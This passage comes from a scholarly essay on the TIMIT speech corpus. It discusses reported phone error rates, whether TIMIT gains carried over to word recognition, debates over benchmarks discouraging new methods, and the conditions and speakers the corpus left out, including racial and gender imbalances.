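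The extra speech also changed which method worked better. Most recognisers start from a filterbank, a fixed calculation of how much energy the sound has in each frequency band. Loweimi and colleagues compared this with letting the network learn its own filters from the raw recording. The filterbank had the lower error rate when the network was trained on TIMIT alone (14.1% against 15.8%), but the learned filters did after pre-training on newspaper speech (12.3% against 13.1%). A fixed calculation leaves the network less to learn, which helps when speech is scarce but can be a limitation when there is plenty of it. A researcher who compared the two methods using only TIMIT's training data would have picked the worse one for anyone with more speech.

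TIMIT's standard training set used to control for differences in training data. If two laboratories trained on the same 3,696 sentences, a convincing difference in their scores had to come from their methods, tuning or computers. A laboratory can now improve its score by collecting more speech, and two papers can report results on the same test sentences from systems whose training data differ a thousandfold in size. The scores still measure how well a finished system recognises TIMIT's phones, but they are useful for comparing methods only when the systems were trained on the same speech from outside TIMIT.

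Researchers have partly adapted by reporting separate best results for different kinds of systems. Ravanelli and colleagues called their 13.8% the best result "with no extra data", and other papers make similar distinctions, though not always consistently. Loweimi and colleagues conclude that their 12.3% is the best result for any system that starts from the raw recording, but wav2vec 2.0 also starts from the raw recording and had a PER of 8.3%.

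Dumoulin Bertucci and Ravanelli (2026), in *Wav2Aug*, used TIMIT to compare five ways of altering the training recordings, not to set a record. They trained a 10-million-weight network on TIMIT alone, using the SpeechBrain toolkit. Their best PER was 15.2%, worse than the toolkit's own result from five years earlier. They had turned off the usual extras to make the comparison.

| Year | Source | Test set | PER, TIMIT only | PER with outside speech |
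|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | Graves and colleagues | Core | 17.7% | |
| 2018 | Vaněk and colleagues | Core | 14.8% | |
| 2019 | *vq-wav2vec* | Not specified | | 11.6% |
| 2020 | Baevski and colleagues | "Standard" test set | | 8.3% |
| 2021 | Ravanelli and colleagues | Not specified | 13.8% | 8.0% |
| 2026 | Loweimi and colleagues | Not specified | 15.3% | 12.3% |
| 2026 | Dumoulin Bertucci and Ravanelli | Not specified | 15.2% | |

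Papers that don't specify a test set probably use the core set, because ready-made scripts such as Kaldi's use it. The best of these 2026 results, 12.3%, is much worse than the 8.04% from 2021.

There may be little left to gain below 8%, since SRI's phoneticians disagreed with MIT's on 5–10% of typical sounds. Disagreements on newer recordings are similar or larger. For *PEDBench*, Shi, Rackauckas and colleagues (2026) asked trained annotators to relabel 100 recordings from each of two other collections. Scored against the original labels, the annotators had a PER of 9.6% on children's speech and 18.3% on speech with foreign accents. TIMIT's speakers, adult Americans reading in a booth, are easier to transcribe, so the figure for TIMIT would probably be lower. But a recogniser with a PER of 8% may already agree with MIT's transcribers about as well as another phonetician would.

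### Which gains reached word recognition

TIMIT scores measure phone recognition, but they were supposed to show which methods would make better word recognisers. There are reasons to doubt that they always do. Vaněk and colleagues consider phone recognition much more sensitive than word recognition to the quality of the sound model, so an improvement on TIMIT may shrink once a system can also use information about words.

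The two tasks also have different right answers. *FA-Bench* (2026) tests programs that receive the correct words and find where each sound starts and ends. Most look up the pronunciations in a dictionary, which often differs from TIMIT's hand-made labels, so their PER on TIMIT is 26–36% even with the correct words. A flawless word recogniser that looked up its phones in a dictionary could therefore score worse than Robinson's network did in 1994. So some of what a phone recogniser learns from TIMIT, such as whether a speaker released a "t", is of little use for finding the word.

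The best evidence that gains on TIMIT carried over to word recognition comes from tests of the same method on both tasks. Halberstadt and Glass tested their combined classifiers on telephone calls to a weather service, with a vocabulary of 1,893 words. Three classifiers had word error rates of 11.3%, 12.0% and 12.1% separately and 10.1% together, a relative reduction of 10–16%. Combining five similar classifiers on TIMIT had removed about 8% of the phone errors, so the benefit was at least as large for words spoken over a telephone line.

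Sainath and colleagues compared two standard ways of describing sound to a recogniser. On an ordinary hidden Markov system, one had a PER of 25.6% and the other 26.3%, but both had 22.7% after the researchers adapted the system to each speaker. A laboratory that tested only the simple system might have published the 0.7-point difference as an improvement, though it would not have helped anyone with a full-scale word recogniser. Sainath and colleagues recommended testing new ideas on top of the complete large-vocabulary method, in the hope that gains found there would also hold elsewhere.

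They also sorted earlier methods that had done well on TIMIT by what became of those methods. Discriminative training had produced very large gains in word recognition. Hidden trajectory models, which scored well on TIMIT in 2007, took too much computing to use with a large vocabulary. Conditional random fields had hardly been tried with one. Neither of these last two methods appears among the leading word recognisers that Baevski and colleagues listed in 2020. Their TIMIT gains are not known to have carried over to word recognition, though this doesn't prove that they would have failed.

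Recurrent neural networks were in a similar position at the time. Robinson's group had used theirs on *Wall Street Journal* sentences in 1993 with good results, but Sainath and colleagues wrote that such networks took too much computation to train for most large-vocabulary work. So a leading TIMIT score and a working word recogniser were not enough to make neural networks popular in the 1990s, and faster computers probably mattered more.

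TIMIT did play a part in the return of neural networks. Mohamed, Dahl and Hinton tried deep networks on it before the approach was common. In 2012 they and eight others, including Sainath, published a joint account by four research groups of deep networks in speech recognition, and Dahl worked with Microsoft researchers on a version for spoken web searches. By 2013, Graves and colleagues could refer to "dramatic improvements in acoustic modelling" from deep networks as something readers already knew about. With TIMIT, a small university group could show cheaply that the idea worked. It is impossible to say whether the large companies would have adopted it anyway, perhaps a year or two later.

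The methods in the 2013 paper also remained in use. Graves and colleagues called large-vocabulary recognition the "obvious next step", and by 2020 Baevski and colleagues were using CTC to train word recognisers. SpeechBrain offers both CTC and the two-network design behind the 17.7% record as standard choices for recognising words.

Pre-training on unlabelled speech also improved word recognition, and it helped most when labelled speech was scarce. Baevski and colleagues tested on two parts of LibriSpeech, one with clear recordings and one with harder ones. When they trained on all 960 hours of transcribed speech, pre-training on about 53,000 hours of audio lowered the word error rate from 2.1% to 1.8% on the clear part and from 4.6% to 3.3% on the harder part. With only ten minutes of transcribed speech, the pre-trained network had word error rates of 4.8% and 8.2%. TIMIT has only about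 three hours of labelled training speech, so its scores probably exaggerate the benefit of pre-training for someone who has plenty of transcripts.

Dumoulin Bertucci and Ravanelli's experiment gives a more recent check, although they didn't design it as one. They tested the same five ways of preparing training data on TIMIT and on four other collections scored by words or characters. SpecAugment, the usual method, blanks out random stretches of time and bands of frequency so that the network can't rely on any one clue. They tried it with two common settings. Their own method, Wav2Aug, applies two random changes, such as added noise, from a list of six or nine. The table gives average error rates, in per cent, over five training runs.

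| Method | TIMIT (phones) | Arabic (words) | German (words) | English talks (words) | Mandarin (characters) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No changes | 16.37 | 20.38 | 11.41 | 10.24 | 6.89 |
| SpecAugment, "LibriSpeech Basic" | 16.09 | 19.79 | 7.31 | 8.20 | 5.98 |
| SpecAugment, "Switchboard Mild" | 15.23 | 19.11 | 7.41 | 8.26 | 5.80 |
| Wav2Aug, six changes | 15.43 | 19.60 | 7.47 | 8.35 | 6.08 |
| Wav2Aug, nine changes | 15.54 | 19.64 | 7.48 | 8.63 | 6.08 |

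The TIMIT results partly agreed with those from the other four collections. Leaving the recordings unchanged was the worst choice on all five, and the best method on TIMIT was first or second on the others. But the TIMIT result for the "LibriSpeech Basic" settings was badly misleading. They lowered the PER by only 0.28 points, less than the typical variation between training runs, so a researcher with no other results might well have abandoned them. Yet they were the best choice for German, where they removed 36% of the word errors, and for English talks, where they removed 20%. The collections also differ in language, size and type of network, so the disagreement can't be attributed only to the difference between recognizing phones and recognizing words. But anyone who uses TIMIT to choose a method for another task faces all of these differences at once.

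### TIMIT as training data

Some researchers now use TIMIT mainly to teach a system about phones, and test the system on other recordings. In *HuPER*, Guo, Lian and colleagues (2026) trained a recogniser on TIMIT and ran it on LibriSpeech. They then trained a second program to combine the recogniser's output with dictionary pronunciations and guess what the speakers had actually said, and retrained the recogniser on these corrected guesses.

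They tested it on five collections of English speech, not including TIMIT, and scored it by phonetic features, so that confusing two similar sounds counts as a smaller error than confusing two very different ones. The average error was 8.8%, compared with 15.8% for the next best recogniser they tested. They started from WavLM, a network that other researchers had already pre-trained on a large amount of speech, though they describe the result as the product of only 100 hours of training data.

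Shi and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, a general model that handles speech and text, on TIMIT's training sentences. Its PER fell from 36.4% to 28.5% on foreign-accented speech and from 30.4% to 24.7% on children's speech, neither of which is in TIMIT. Part of the gain may come from learning to answer in the right set of phones.

General models that haven't had this kind of training do less well on TIMIT than its record scores would suggest. *PRiSM* (Bharadwaj, Li and colleagues, 2026) included TIMIT as one of six phone recognition tests, also scored by phonetic features. Three systems tied for the lowest error on TIMIT, 13.1%, and two of them had errors below 10% on both tests of accented English. The higher error on TIMIT seems odd, because its speakers are native and were recorded in a soundproofed booth. The most likely explanation is that systems of this kind are usually trained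 on pronunciations that a program has worked out from the spelling, not on hand-made labels like TIMIT's.

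## Whether shared error rates discouraged new approaches

In 1995, eight years after DARPA's speech contests began, Hervé Bourlard told a European conference that researchers should be willing to accept higher error rates. *Towards increasing speech recognition error rates* (Bourlard, 1995) argued that pursuing whatever lowers the word error rate often leads to "the suppression of innovation". Bourlard, Hynek Hermansky and Nelson Morgan published a version in *Speech Communication* the next year.

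### The case for higher error rates

The argument has five steps:

1. Researchers have tuned the leading methods for years.
2. A really new method has had no such tuning, so its error rate will almost certainly be higher at first.
3. Researchers, reviewers and funders favour methods that lower the error rate.
4. They therefore drop new methods before anyone has had time to improve them.
5. The difficult problems that remain will probably need new methods, so progress on them stalls.

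Bourlard thought the field had settled into a local minimum, the kind of point where hill climbing gets stuck. Suppose a recogniser has one dial with eight settings:

| Setting | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error rate | 30% | 26% | 24% | 27% | 33% | 28% | 19% | 17% |

An engineer who starts at setting 1 and keeps only the changes that help will move to 2, then to 3, and stop there. Setting 8 is much better, but the engineer would have to accept error rates of 27%, 33% and 28% on the way to it. They could jump straight to 8 if they knew it was there, but in research nobody knows in advance where the better setting is.

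Hermansky and Morgan (2003), in *Show What You Know*, later expressed this as error = F(P), where P stands for all of a system's parameters. If F has a single minimum, small improvements will eventually reach it. They thought the real F was almost certainly more complicated, so the error rate might have to rise before it could reach its lowest value.

New methods also need time to overtake established ones. Suppose the standard method has an error rate of 24% and tuning removes 5% of its errors each year, while a new method starts at 32% and loses 10% of its errors each year. After three years the standard method is at 20.6% and the new one is at 23.3%. The new method doesn't take the lead until the sixth year, so a researcher with a three-year grant would have to report that it had failed to beat the standard one.

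The weakness of the argument is that most methods with high error rates are bad. Hermansky and Morgan admit that random mistakes are more likely to hurt a system than to help it, which gives readers a good reason to distrust a poor result. A reviewer therefore needs some way to tell a promising method with poor results from a bad one. In the example, the new method improves twice as fast from the start, and anyone who saw its scores each year would notice. So a shared test could help an immature method if researchers published its early scores.

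Bourlard gave examples of methods that had raised the error rate, in one case to 130%, before lowering it. (The rate can exceed 100% because insertions count as errors.) In other examples the error rates were still going up. The proposals included merging the models of sound and language, making more use of how speech changes over time, and imitating human hearing.

*Towards Subband-Based Speech Recognition*, by Bourlard, Dupont and colleagues, describes another idea that the 1996 paper's three authors were working on. The method divided the sound into a few frequency bands, ran a separate recogniser on each, and combined the results. The recognisers used hidden Markov models, either alone or combined with neural networks, so even this new approach kept much of the standard system. The 1996 paper's authors also had a stake in its argument. Hermansky and Morgan later said that it had dealt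 largely with approaches they were proposing themselves.

### What the replies said

*Speech Communication* printed several replies in the same issue. Atal (1996), Flanagan (1996) and Furui (1996) each wrote a page or two under the title *Comments on "Towards increasing speech recognition error rates"*. Lori Lamel and Jean-Luc Gauvain, whose system had won DARPA's main newspaper test in 1993, wrote another with Joseph Mariani. A year earlier, in *Speech Recognition by Machines* (Atal, 1995), Bishnu Atal of AT&T Bell Laboratories had described "tremendous progress" in the field and attributed it to researchers solving some of the basic problems caused by variation in speech.

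Frederick Jelinek, who had led IBM's work on statistical recognition, wrote a longer reply. He was known for saying that airplanes don't flap their wings, meaning that a machine need not copy the way people do something. In the reply he put this more mildly, writing that airplanes "have wings nevertheless" and that engineers should of course try to use what they know about hearing and speech production. Hermansky quotes the reply in slides that the International Speech Communication Association put online (ISCA, 2014).

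That concedes part of what the three authors wanted. But the quotation is weak evidence of how far Jelinek agreed, because Hermansky cuts it off mid-sentence and was one of the people Jelinek was answering. The quotation also concerns which knowledge to build into a recogniser, and one could accept all of it and still insist that the result should have a lower error rate.

### The results that researchers didn't publish

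By 2003, Hermansky and Morgan had changed their minds about who was to blame, or had at least become more specific. They observed that nearly every paper on speech recognition tested the same hypothesis, that "the performance of the system improves". As reviewers and editors, both men had rarely seen anyone submit a negative result without a positive one to make up for it, so they suspected that self-censorship by authors was at least a major cause of this pattern.

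This weakens the claim that reviewers suppressed new methods, though perhaps not by much. Authors may have kept failures to themselves because they expected reviewers to reject them, which would leave no rejection letters as evidence. Researchers may also have lost interest in their own failures, without any pressure from reviewers. *State-of-the-Art* (Campolo, 2025), an essay on benchmarking, quotes a 2015 talk in which Mark Liberman called repeated training and testing "addictive", like gambling. Researchers who enjoyed watching the error rate fall may have avoided experiments that raised it.

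Leaving failures unpublished also makes the published successes less trustworthy. Suppose forty laboratories test a change that makes no difference, and each uses the usual 95% standard for statistical significance. On average, one of them will see a significant improvement by chance. If only that laboratory publishes, readers will think the change works. Hermansky and Morgan compared hearing only about successes to throwing away half of the information.

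They wanted journals to judge an experiment by the importance of its question and the skill of the work, whether the error rate rose or fell. They also wanted researchers to push their methods until those methods failed. If a paper showed that more of some ingredient lowers the error rate but stopped before the point where it starts to do harm, other laboratories would have to find that point themselves.

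Hermansky and Morgan also questioned the task itself, in which machines had mostly chosen one item from a fixed list since the 1950s. They wondered how the field would have developed if researchers had asked machines to pick out certain words and reject everything else, including noises and unknown words. Six years later, *Research Developments and Directions in Speech Recognition and Understanding, Part 1* (Baker, Deng and colleagues, 2009), which Morgan co-wrote, named a related problem as a priority for future research. Recognisers tended to replace a rare word, often the most informative one, with a common word that sounded similar, and did so with too much confidence.

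Word error rate gives engineers little reason to fix errors on surnames. If a surname occurs once in a thousand words, getting it wrong adds 0.1 percentage points to the error rate, the same as getting one "the" wrong. An engineer could spend a year on surnames and make a recogniser much more useful, yet barely improve its score in a contest.

### Better numbers and less insight

In a 2017 essay, Church complained that papers were reporting better and better numbers but "less and less insight", and worried that the research literature was becoming "a giant leaderboard", a public ranking of systems by their scores. He described how authors had adapted to tired reviewers by putting their results in a table under the heading "Evaluation", with their own best number in bold, so that the reviewer could skip straight to it. Papers that followed this convention were more likely to be accepted.

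Church had once heard an industrial researcher give a talk that amounted to "I did it" but refuse to explain how, because the employer wanted to keep the method secret. Church wrote that with neural networks, the authors no longer knew how the machine did it either. He thought a high score should start a discussion of why a method works. He still considered leaderboards useful because they let readers compare a method with its competitors.

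Bourlard, Hermansky and Morgan feared that low error rates would keep out unfamiliar methods, whereas Church thought they were letting in methods that nobody understood. Both concerns can be valid, but they have different remedies. Publishing more failures wouldn't explain why the successful methods work, and requiring an explanation for every success might make it harder to publish a new method that works for unknown reasons.

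Church does give one example of reviewers rejecting a new idea. SIGIR, the main conference on searching text, turned down the paper on PageRank, the method Google's founders devised for ranking web pages by the links between them. Prominent members of that community later defended the decision to Church on the grounds that the paper's evaluation was inadequate. The paper went on to receive about 10,000 citations. This fits Bourlard's argument, since reviewers rejected an important idea because its numbers weren't good enough. But PageRank still succeeded, through a company. A method without that backing might have disappeared, and then nobody would cite it as an example.

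Researchers still make these complaints. *On Tables with Numbers, with Numbers* (Kogkalidis and Chatzikyriakidis, 2025) objects to computational linguists' "obsession with tables with numbers". *Position* (Diaz-Rodriguez, 2026) argues that chasing scores leaves negative results underreported and favours laboratories that can afford large experiments. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025) covers about 100 works from 2014 to 2024 that criticise benchmarks, more than half of them published since the start of 2023. Because it looked only for criticism, the count reflects researchers' concern but doesn't measure how much research the benchmarks have discouraged.

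### Koch and Peterson's monoculture

*From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture* (Koch and Peterson, 2024) tries to document the effect on AI research as a whole. (Bernard Koch also led the study of how researchers reuse datasets.) Koch and Peterson compare the field to a farm that grows a single crop, ever-larger neural networks. They argue that benchmarks reward accuracy above everything else, so the safest career choice is to make a small change to the current record-holder.

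They interviewed 45 people from universities, companies and government, and read archives going back to the 1950s. They also counted papers on five kinds of method among 90,000 published between 1993 and 2018 at 14 leading conferences. The number on neural networks rose sharply in 2013, while the numbers on the other methods stayed roughly level. Because the field was growing quickly, the other methods' share of papers shrank.

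The count is good evidence that research narrowed, but something besides benchmarking must also have changed around 2012. DARPA's contests began in 1987, and Koch and Peterson themselves describe the next 25 years as fairly varied, with decision trees, Bayesian networks, support vector machines and neural networks popular at different times.

Koch and Peterson point to AlexNet, a neural network that in 2012 easily won a contest on ImageNet, a collection of more than a million labelled pictures. Its design was nearly the same as that of a 1989 network, but it ran on graphics cards, which allowed its makers to increase the number of adjustable weights from about 10,000 to 60 million. Other methods gained much less from graphics cards and large datasets. They also note that companies with both then began to outspend governments. In 2022, Google, Microsoft and Meta spent at least $20 billion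 on AI, while the US government spent a little over $6 billion.

Benchmarks still matter in this account, because they made accuracy the goal and larger networks were more accurate. A later abstract on the same thesis, *The Social Structure of Scientific Evaluation*, describes a "symbiosis" between benchmarks and neural networks. The networks did well on benchmarks, and because people found them hard to understand, they became harder to judge in any other way.

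Koch and Peterson also point out that tables reporting only accuracy have largely replaced learning curves, which are graphs of accuracy against the number of training examples. Early machine learning papers often included these curves, and methods that could learn from little data did well on them. The ranking of methods can depend on the amount of data, as it did when Loweimi and colleagues compared fixed and learned filters on TIMIT. A learning curve would show the change in ranking, which a table with one error rate for each method leaves out.

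None of this proves that the narrowing did harm. If the neglected methods were worse, researchers were right to leave them. Koch and Peterson don't claim to know whether a monoculture produces more or less knowledge than freer research, and they acknowledge that AI progressed fastest after its researchers gave up much of their freedom.

### How a shared test can help an unpopular method

The first DARPA contests are the best evidence that shared error rates did not discourage new approaches. According to Koch and Peterson, the 1987 contest compared a rule-based system from Carnegie Mellon University with a system from the company BBN that used hidden Markov models. John Makhoul, who helped build BBN's system, told them that linguists used to dismiss such models as "dumb engineering". BBN won narrowly, which could have been luck. DARPA invited five more teams the following year, and the hidden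 Markov model won decisively. Carnegie Mellon's later system, SPHINX, used hidden Markov models too.

Two rounds of testing more or less settled this question after years of argument. The result also contradicts the claim that a new method always scores worse at first. Hidden Markov models were new to many of the researchers whose systems they outperformed, but IBM had been developing them since the 1970s without having to win a public contest each year. So the contests may have helped a method that had already matured elsewhere.

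The older way of distributing money was hardly open to outsiders either. *To Build Our Future, We Must Know Our Past* (2023) reports interviews with senior language researchers who remembered "patient money" from DARPA, with no required results. Such funding seems well suited to slow ideas, but the same people remembered a tiny community where everybody knew each other. In an interview quoted by Koch and Peterson, Edward Feigenbaum, an AI researcher who benefited from the system, recalled that the students of a few famous professors were "in" and others were out. An unknown researcher with a strange idea would probably have had a better chance with a test that anyone could take.

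TIMIT was especially open in this way, since any laboratory could buy it cheaply. Robinson's recurrent network and the later deep networks did well on it before most of the field adopted such methods. In *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Moritz Hardt describes the later success of deep learning as "a triumph for the benchmarking enterprise". He accepts many criticisms of benchmarks but also calls their success in driving progress an "undeniable fact".

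Neural networks don't fit Bourlard, Hermansky and Morgan's argument well, because people neglected them despite their good scores. Koch and Peterson say that neural networks fell out of favour by the early 2000s because training was slow and unreliable. *Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science* (2025) adds that many researchers thought they needed too much computing and lacked theoretical elegance. If so, researchers had reasons for avoiding them that had little to do with error rates. In a 2015 lecture, Hermansky described deep neural networks as the usual choice for a speech recogniser. In the slides, *Auditory Perception in Speech Technology*, he put the question "Why to rock the boat?" beside a graph of error rates.

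However, neural networks were an unpopular method that later succeeded. If a method had performed badly at first and everyone had abandoned it in 1996, it would have left few papers behind, so we can't tell from successful examples how many good ideas were lost.

### TIMIT, contests or money

TIMIT itself is the least likely cause. Bourlard complained about word error rates, which DARPA's official contests measured but TIMIT scores mostly did not. The systems that Lopes and Perdigão list for TIMIT also use quite varied methods, including some that researchers had hardly used on large vocabularies. If anything, TIMIT seems to have given researchers a place to test unusual methods.

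Good evidence that TIMIT discouraged new approaches would be a method that scored badly on it, lost its supporters, and later proved useful elsewhere. In Dumoulin Bertucci and Ravanelli's experiment, the best settings for German barely helped on TIMIT. Researchers could abandon a useful method after a result like this, but that didn't happen here, because the technique was already in common use.

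Contests in general are more likely to have discouraged new approaches. Baker and colleagues wrote in 2009 that hidden Markov models still predominated in speech recognition more than thirty years after their introduction. Their group's task was to look for directions that researchers had not adequately pursued or that funders had not supported. Yet they also called shared recordings and rigorous tests critical to progress. Hidden Markov models may have lasted because contests discouraged work on alternatives, or because nothing else worked as well on the computers of the time.

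Speech researchers had regular contests from 1987, while the language researchers interviewed in *To Build Our Future, We Must Know Our Past* placed the rise of benchmarks in the late 1990s and early 2000s. If contests narrow research, the variety of methods should have fallen about a decade earlier in speech than in language processing. Koch and Peterson's count can't show whether it did, because it starts in 1993, after the speech contests began, and none of the 14 conferences specialises in speech. A fairly ordinary study could extend the count to speech papers from the early 1980s.

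The effects of the contests are hard to separate from those of the funding, because DARPA supplied both. Koch and Peterson say that the winner of a contest got the grant, so a laboratory that tried a risky method could lose both its ranking and its funding. The most useful comparison would be between laboratories that entered with DARPA money and those that entered without it. If those without it took more risks, the grants were probably the problem; if not, the ranking alone may have been enough to make people cautious. LIMSI, Lamel and Gauvain's laboratory in France, used hidden Markov models like most of its American rivals, which slightly favours the second explanation, but one laboratory proves very little. Records of rejected papers and grant proposals would also help, but the public evidence on rejections is so far mostly anecdotes, such as Church's story about PageRank and Hermansky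 and Morgan's memories of editing.

Slow computers could have produced much the same pattern even without contests or funders. AlexNet is the best evidence for this, since a design from 1989 needed little more than better hardware and more data to win in 2012. On TIMIT, where the amount of training speech stayed roughly constant, Graves and colleagues' much larger recurrent networks made about a third fewer errors in 2013 than Robinson's had in 1994. Using modern computers and the same 3,696 sentences, researchers could train other methods that laboratories gave up in the 1990s. If several of them now beat that period's hidden Markov models by a wide margin, slow computers would explain much of the neglect. If a method also beat those models on 1990s computers after a few more years of tuning, abandoning it would be the kind of loss that Bourlard had in mind.

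## The speech and speakers TIMIT did not test

A laboratory could score very well on TIMIT without learning whether its recogniser worked on telephone calls, in a moving car or for people with foreign accents. Recording native speakers as they read in a quiet booth was a reasonable way to study how Americans pronounce sounds, but it removed much of what makes everyday speech hard to recognise.

### Conversation, noise and microphones

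An experiment by Mitch Weintraub, described in Lippmann (1997), *Speech recognition by machines and humans*, shows how much easier it is to recognise read speech than conversation. People held conversations like the telephone calls in the Switchboard collection, then read transcripts of them aloud. The recogniser got 52.6% of the words wrong in the conversations but only 28.8% in the readings. Since the words were the same, the style of speaking accounted for almost half of the errors in the conversations.

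Lippmann also compared people with the best machines of the time on six collections of recordings. TIMIT was not one of them, but several of the others also consist of adults reading prepared material. These are the error rates for five of the six, counted in words, letters or, for the digits, whole strings:

| Speech | People | Best machine |
|---|---|---|
| Digits, read aloud | 0.009% | 0.72% |
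| Letters of the alphabet, read aloud | 1.6% | 5% |
| Questions and commands about ships, read aloud | 0.1% | 3.6% |
| Business news read in an office, close microphone | about 0.4% | 6.6% |
| Business news read in an office, cheap microphone | 0.8% | about 24% |
| Newspaper sentences with car noise | about 1% | 12.8% |
| Telephone conversations | 4% | 43% |

In the office, the cheap microphone more than tripled the recognizer's errors, even though the recognizer had methods for adapting to different microphones. For the car test, researchers added road noise until the speech had only ten times the power of the noise. Recognizers that did not adapt to the noise got more than 40% of the words wrong.

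The comparison isn't entirely even. Lippmann used the best machine for each collection, although no single machine was best on all of them. In the office test, a majority vote among three listeners removed many of the listeners' mistakes. Individual listeners still got far fewer words wrong than the machine, 1.9% on average.

Some of Lippmann's evidence supports testing sounds, as TIMIT does. People who heard nonsense sentences, where the surrounding words gave almost no help, got only 2% of the words wrong. The best machine got 17% wrong on a different task with a similar vocabulary and no grammar to help it. Lippmann concluded that machines needed to become much better at recognising the sounds themselves. Phone recognition was therefore worth testing, but researchers also needed to test it outside a quiet booth.

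TIMIT's makers already had recordings for one harder test, made with the more distant microphone, but NIST had left them off the disc. Garofolo published them in *FFMTIMIT* (1996), six years after the disc came out. The Linguistic Data Consortium suggests using them to develop recognisers that cope better with noise.

By then, nobody could retrieve the recordings of 17 speakers from the tape archives. None of the 17 is in the core test set, so a laboratory can still test a recogniser on the same 192 readings recorded through both microphones. The test would be fairly mild, because a filter can remove most of the noise. A microphone across a living room would also pick up echoes and other people's voices.

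### TIMIT over the telephone

The telephone company NYNEX made a harder version of TIMIT. Fisher (1993), in *NTIMIT*, explains that NYNEX's engineers sent all 6,300 recordings through a telephone handset and across the company's network, then recorded the output. TIMIT's labels still applied, so nobody had to label the sounds again. The network carried frequencies from about 300 to 3,400 hertz, while TIMIT's recordings can contain frequencies up to 8,000 hertz.

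In *Phonetic Classification on Wide-Band and Telephone Quality Speech*, Chigier measured how much telephone speech reduced accuracy in phone classification, an easier task than recognition, using Lee and Hon's 160 sentences and 39 classes. A classifier trained on the clean recordings classified 74.8% of the sounds correctly. Another trained on the telephone versions classified 66.5% correctly, making about a third more errors.

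Accuracy fell much more for some sounds than for others. It fell by 29 percentage points for "f", 28 for "g", 27 for "k" and 22 for "s". Much of an "s" is a high hiss that the telephone removes. The second classifier lost this accuracy even though it had been trained on telephone speech, so one trained only on clean recordings would probably have lost more.

Someone who used TIMIT to choose between versions of Chigier's classifier would have chosen well for telephone calls too, but would have expected too few errors. As Chigier gave the classifier more information about each sound, its error rate on a development set fell by about 14 points in both cases, from 39.6% to 25.8% on the clean recordings and from 48.1% to 34.1% on the telephone recordings. But these were all versions of one classifier, and the telephone might raise the error rate of a very different method by more or by less.

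### Meaning, several speakers and other languages

A phone error rate doesn't measure whether a system understands what was said. DARPA tested that separately, with questions about air travel. Each TIMIT recording also contains only one person's speech, so a recogniser never has to work out who is talking or whether a noise is speech. Lippmann warned that many of the best recognisers of 1997 could mistake passing noises for well-formed sentences.

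*Decoding disparities* tested four systems on conversations between nurses and patients at home, and its results show how much these omissions can matter. Amazon's general recogniser was the most accurate, but its average word error rate was 59%. The rate was 86% for utterances of fewer than five words, mainly because the software often attributed words to the wrong person, even when it had recognised them correctly. A version of wav2vec had a median error rate of 91%, although wav2vec 2.0 had one of the lowest phone error rates on TIMIT. Word and phone error rates aren't directly comparable, but nobody could have used the TIMIT score to predict the result with patients.

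TIMIT's labels also describe only the sounds of American English, so its scores are not evidence that a method works in a language with different sounds. Markl and McNulty (2022), in *Language technology practitioners as language managers*, point out that most of the world's language communities have no speech recognition at all. At the time, Apple's Siri supported no language indigenous to Africa, the Americas, Oceania or the Indian subcontinent. Recognition of American English could improve for years without helping people who speak only languages without speech recognition.

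### Who the speakers were

TIMIT's speaker file gives each person's birth date, height, education and race. The chapter *Datasets* counts the speakers by race and sex, using the file's own categories:

| Category | Men | Women | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 402 | 176 | 578 |
| Black | 15 | 11 | 26 |
| American Indian | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Spanish-American | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Oriental | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Unknown | 12 | 5 | 17 |
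| Total | 436 | 192 | 628 |

These figures leave out two of the 630 speakers. Garofolo and colleagues count 438 men and 192 women, so both missing speakers must be men. The documentation of NLTK, a programming toolkit that reads TIMIT's files, lists the same six categories, so the table probably doesn't omit a whole group. Two blank or mistyped entries would explain the difference. Even if both men were Black, Black speakers would make up only 4.4% of the corpus, at a time when about 12% of Americans were Black.

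NIST did not consider race when it chose the test speakers. If it had picked the 24 core speakers at random, the set would have contained one Black speaker on average, with about a 36% chance of containing none. Suppose the set contains one, and a recogniser has an error rate of 40% for that person and 20% for everyone else. Its overall error rate would be 20.8%. The extra 0.8 points are about as large as the typical chance variation in a test on 24 people, so a recogniser could have twice the error rate for Black speakers without noticeably changing its score.

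On the same assumption, the complete test set would have about seven Black speakers. The group is small, but a researcher who reported its error rate separately would probably have noticed a gap of 20 points. The information needed to do this has been on the disc since 1990. However, the speakers read formal sentences aloud, mostly at their workplace, so they may have spoken differently than they would at home.

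Texas Instruments also recorded a few "auxiliary" speakers, who had foreign accents or severe speech or hearing problems. NIST left their recordings off the disc. Keeping them out of the training data made sense for a study of how native speakers pronounce American English, but they would have made a useful extra test. Foreign accents are still difficult for recognisers, including the general model that Shi and colleagues trained on TIMIT.

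The shortage of women may matter too, though its effect depends on the recordings. Markl and McNulty cite a study by Garnerin and colleagues in which recognisers trained on read speech with too few women worked better for men. Adding women's voices improved results for women without worsening them for men. But in an earlier study of broadcast news, Martine Adda-Decker and Lori Lamel found fewer errors for women. Women in those broadcasts were more likely to be presenters, who speak formally, while men were more likely to be guests speaking spontaneously.

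### African American English

Many African Americans speak African American English, which has its own consistent rules of grammar and pronunciation. One feature is the habitual "be", as in "I be in my office by 7:30", which means the speaker is usually there by then. Martin (2021), in *Spoken Corpora Data, Automatic Speech Recognition, and Bias Against African American Language*, searched for the habitual "be" in the transcripts of TIMIT, Switchboard and two other collections that researchers use to train and test recognisers. It was far rarer in all four than in a collection of interviews with African Americans, and it appeared beside a narrower range of words.

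The finding is stronger evidence about Switchboard than about TIMIT's speakers. People in Switchboard chose their own words, whereas TIMIT's speakers read prepared sentences from a screen. The 26 Black speakers could not have used a habitual "be" unless one of those sentences contained it. Martin's count for TIMIT therefore reflects the choices of the people who wrote and selected the sentences.

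In *Racial disparities in automated speech recognition* (2020), Koenecke, Nam and colleagues tested systems from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft on interviews in which 73 Black and 42 white Americans spoke freely. They took 2,141 excerpts from each group, matched by age, sex and length and totaling 19.8 hours. The average word error rate was 35% for Black speakers and 19% for white speakers. It was 41% for Black men, 30% for Black women, 21% for white men and 17% for white women.

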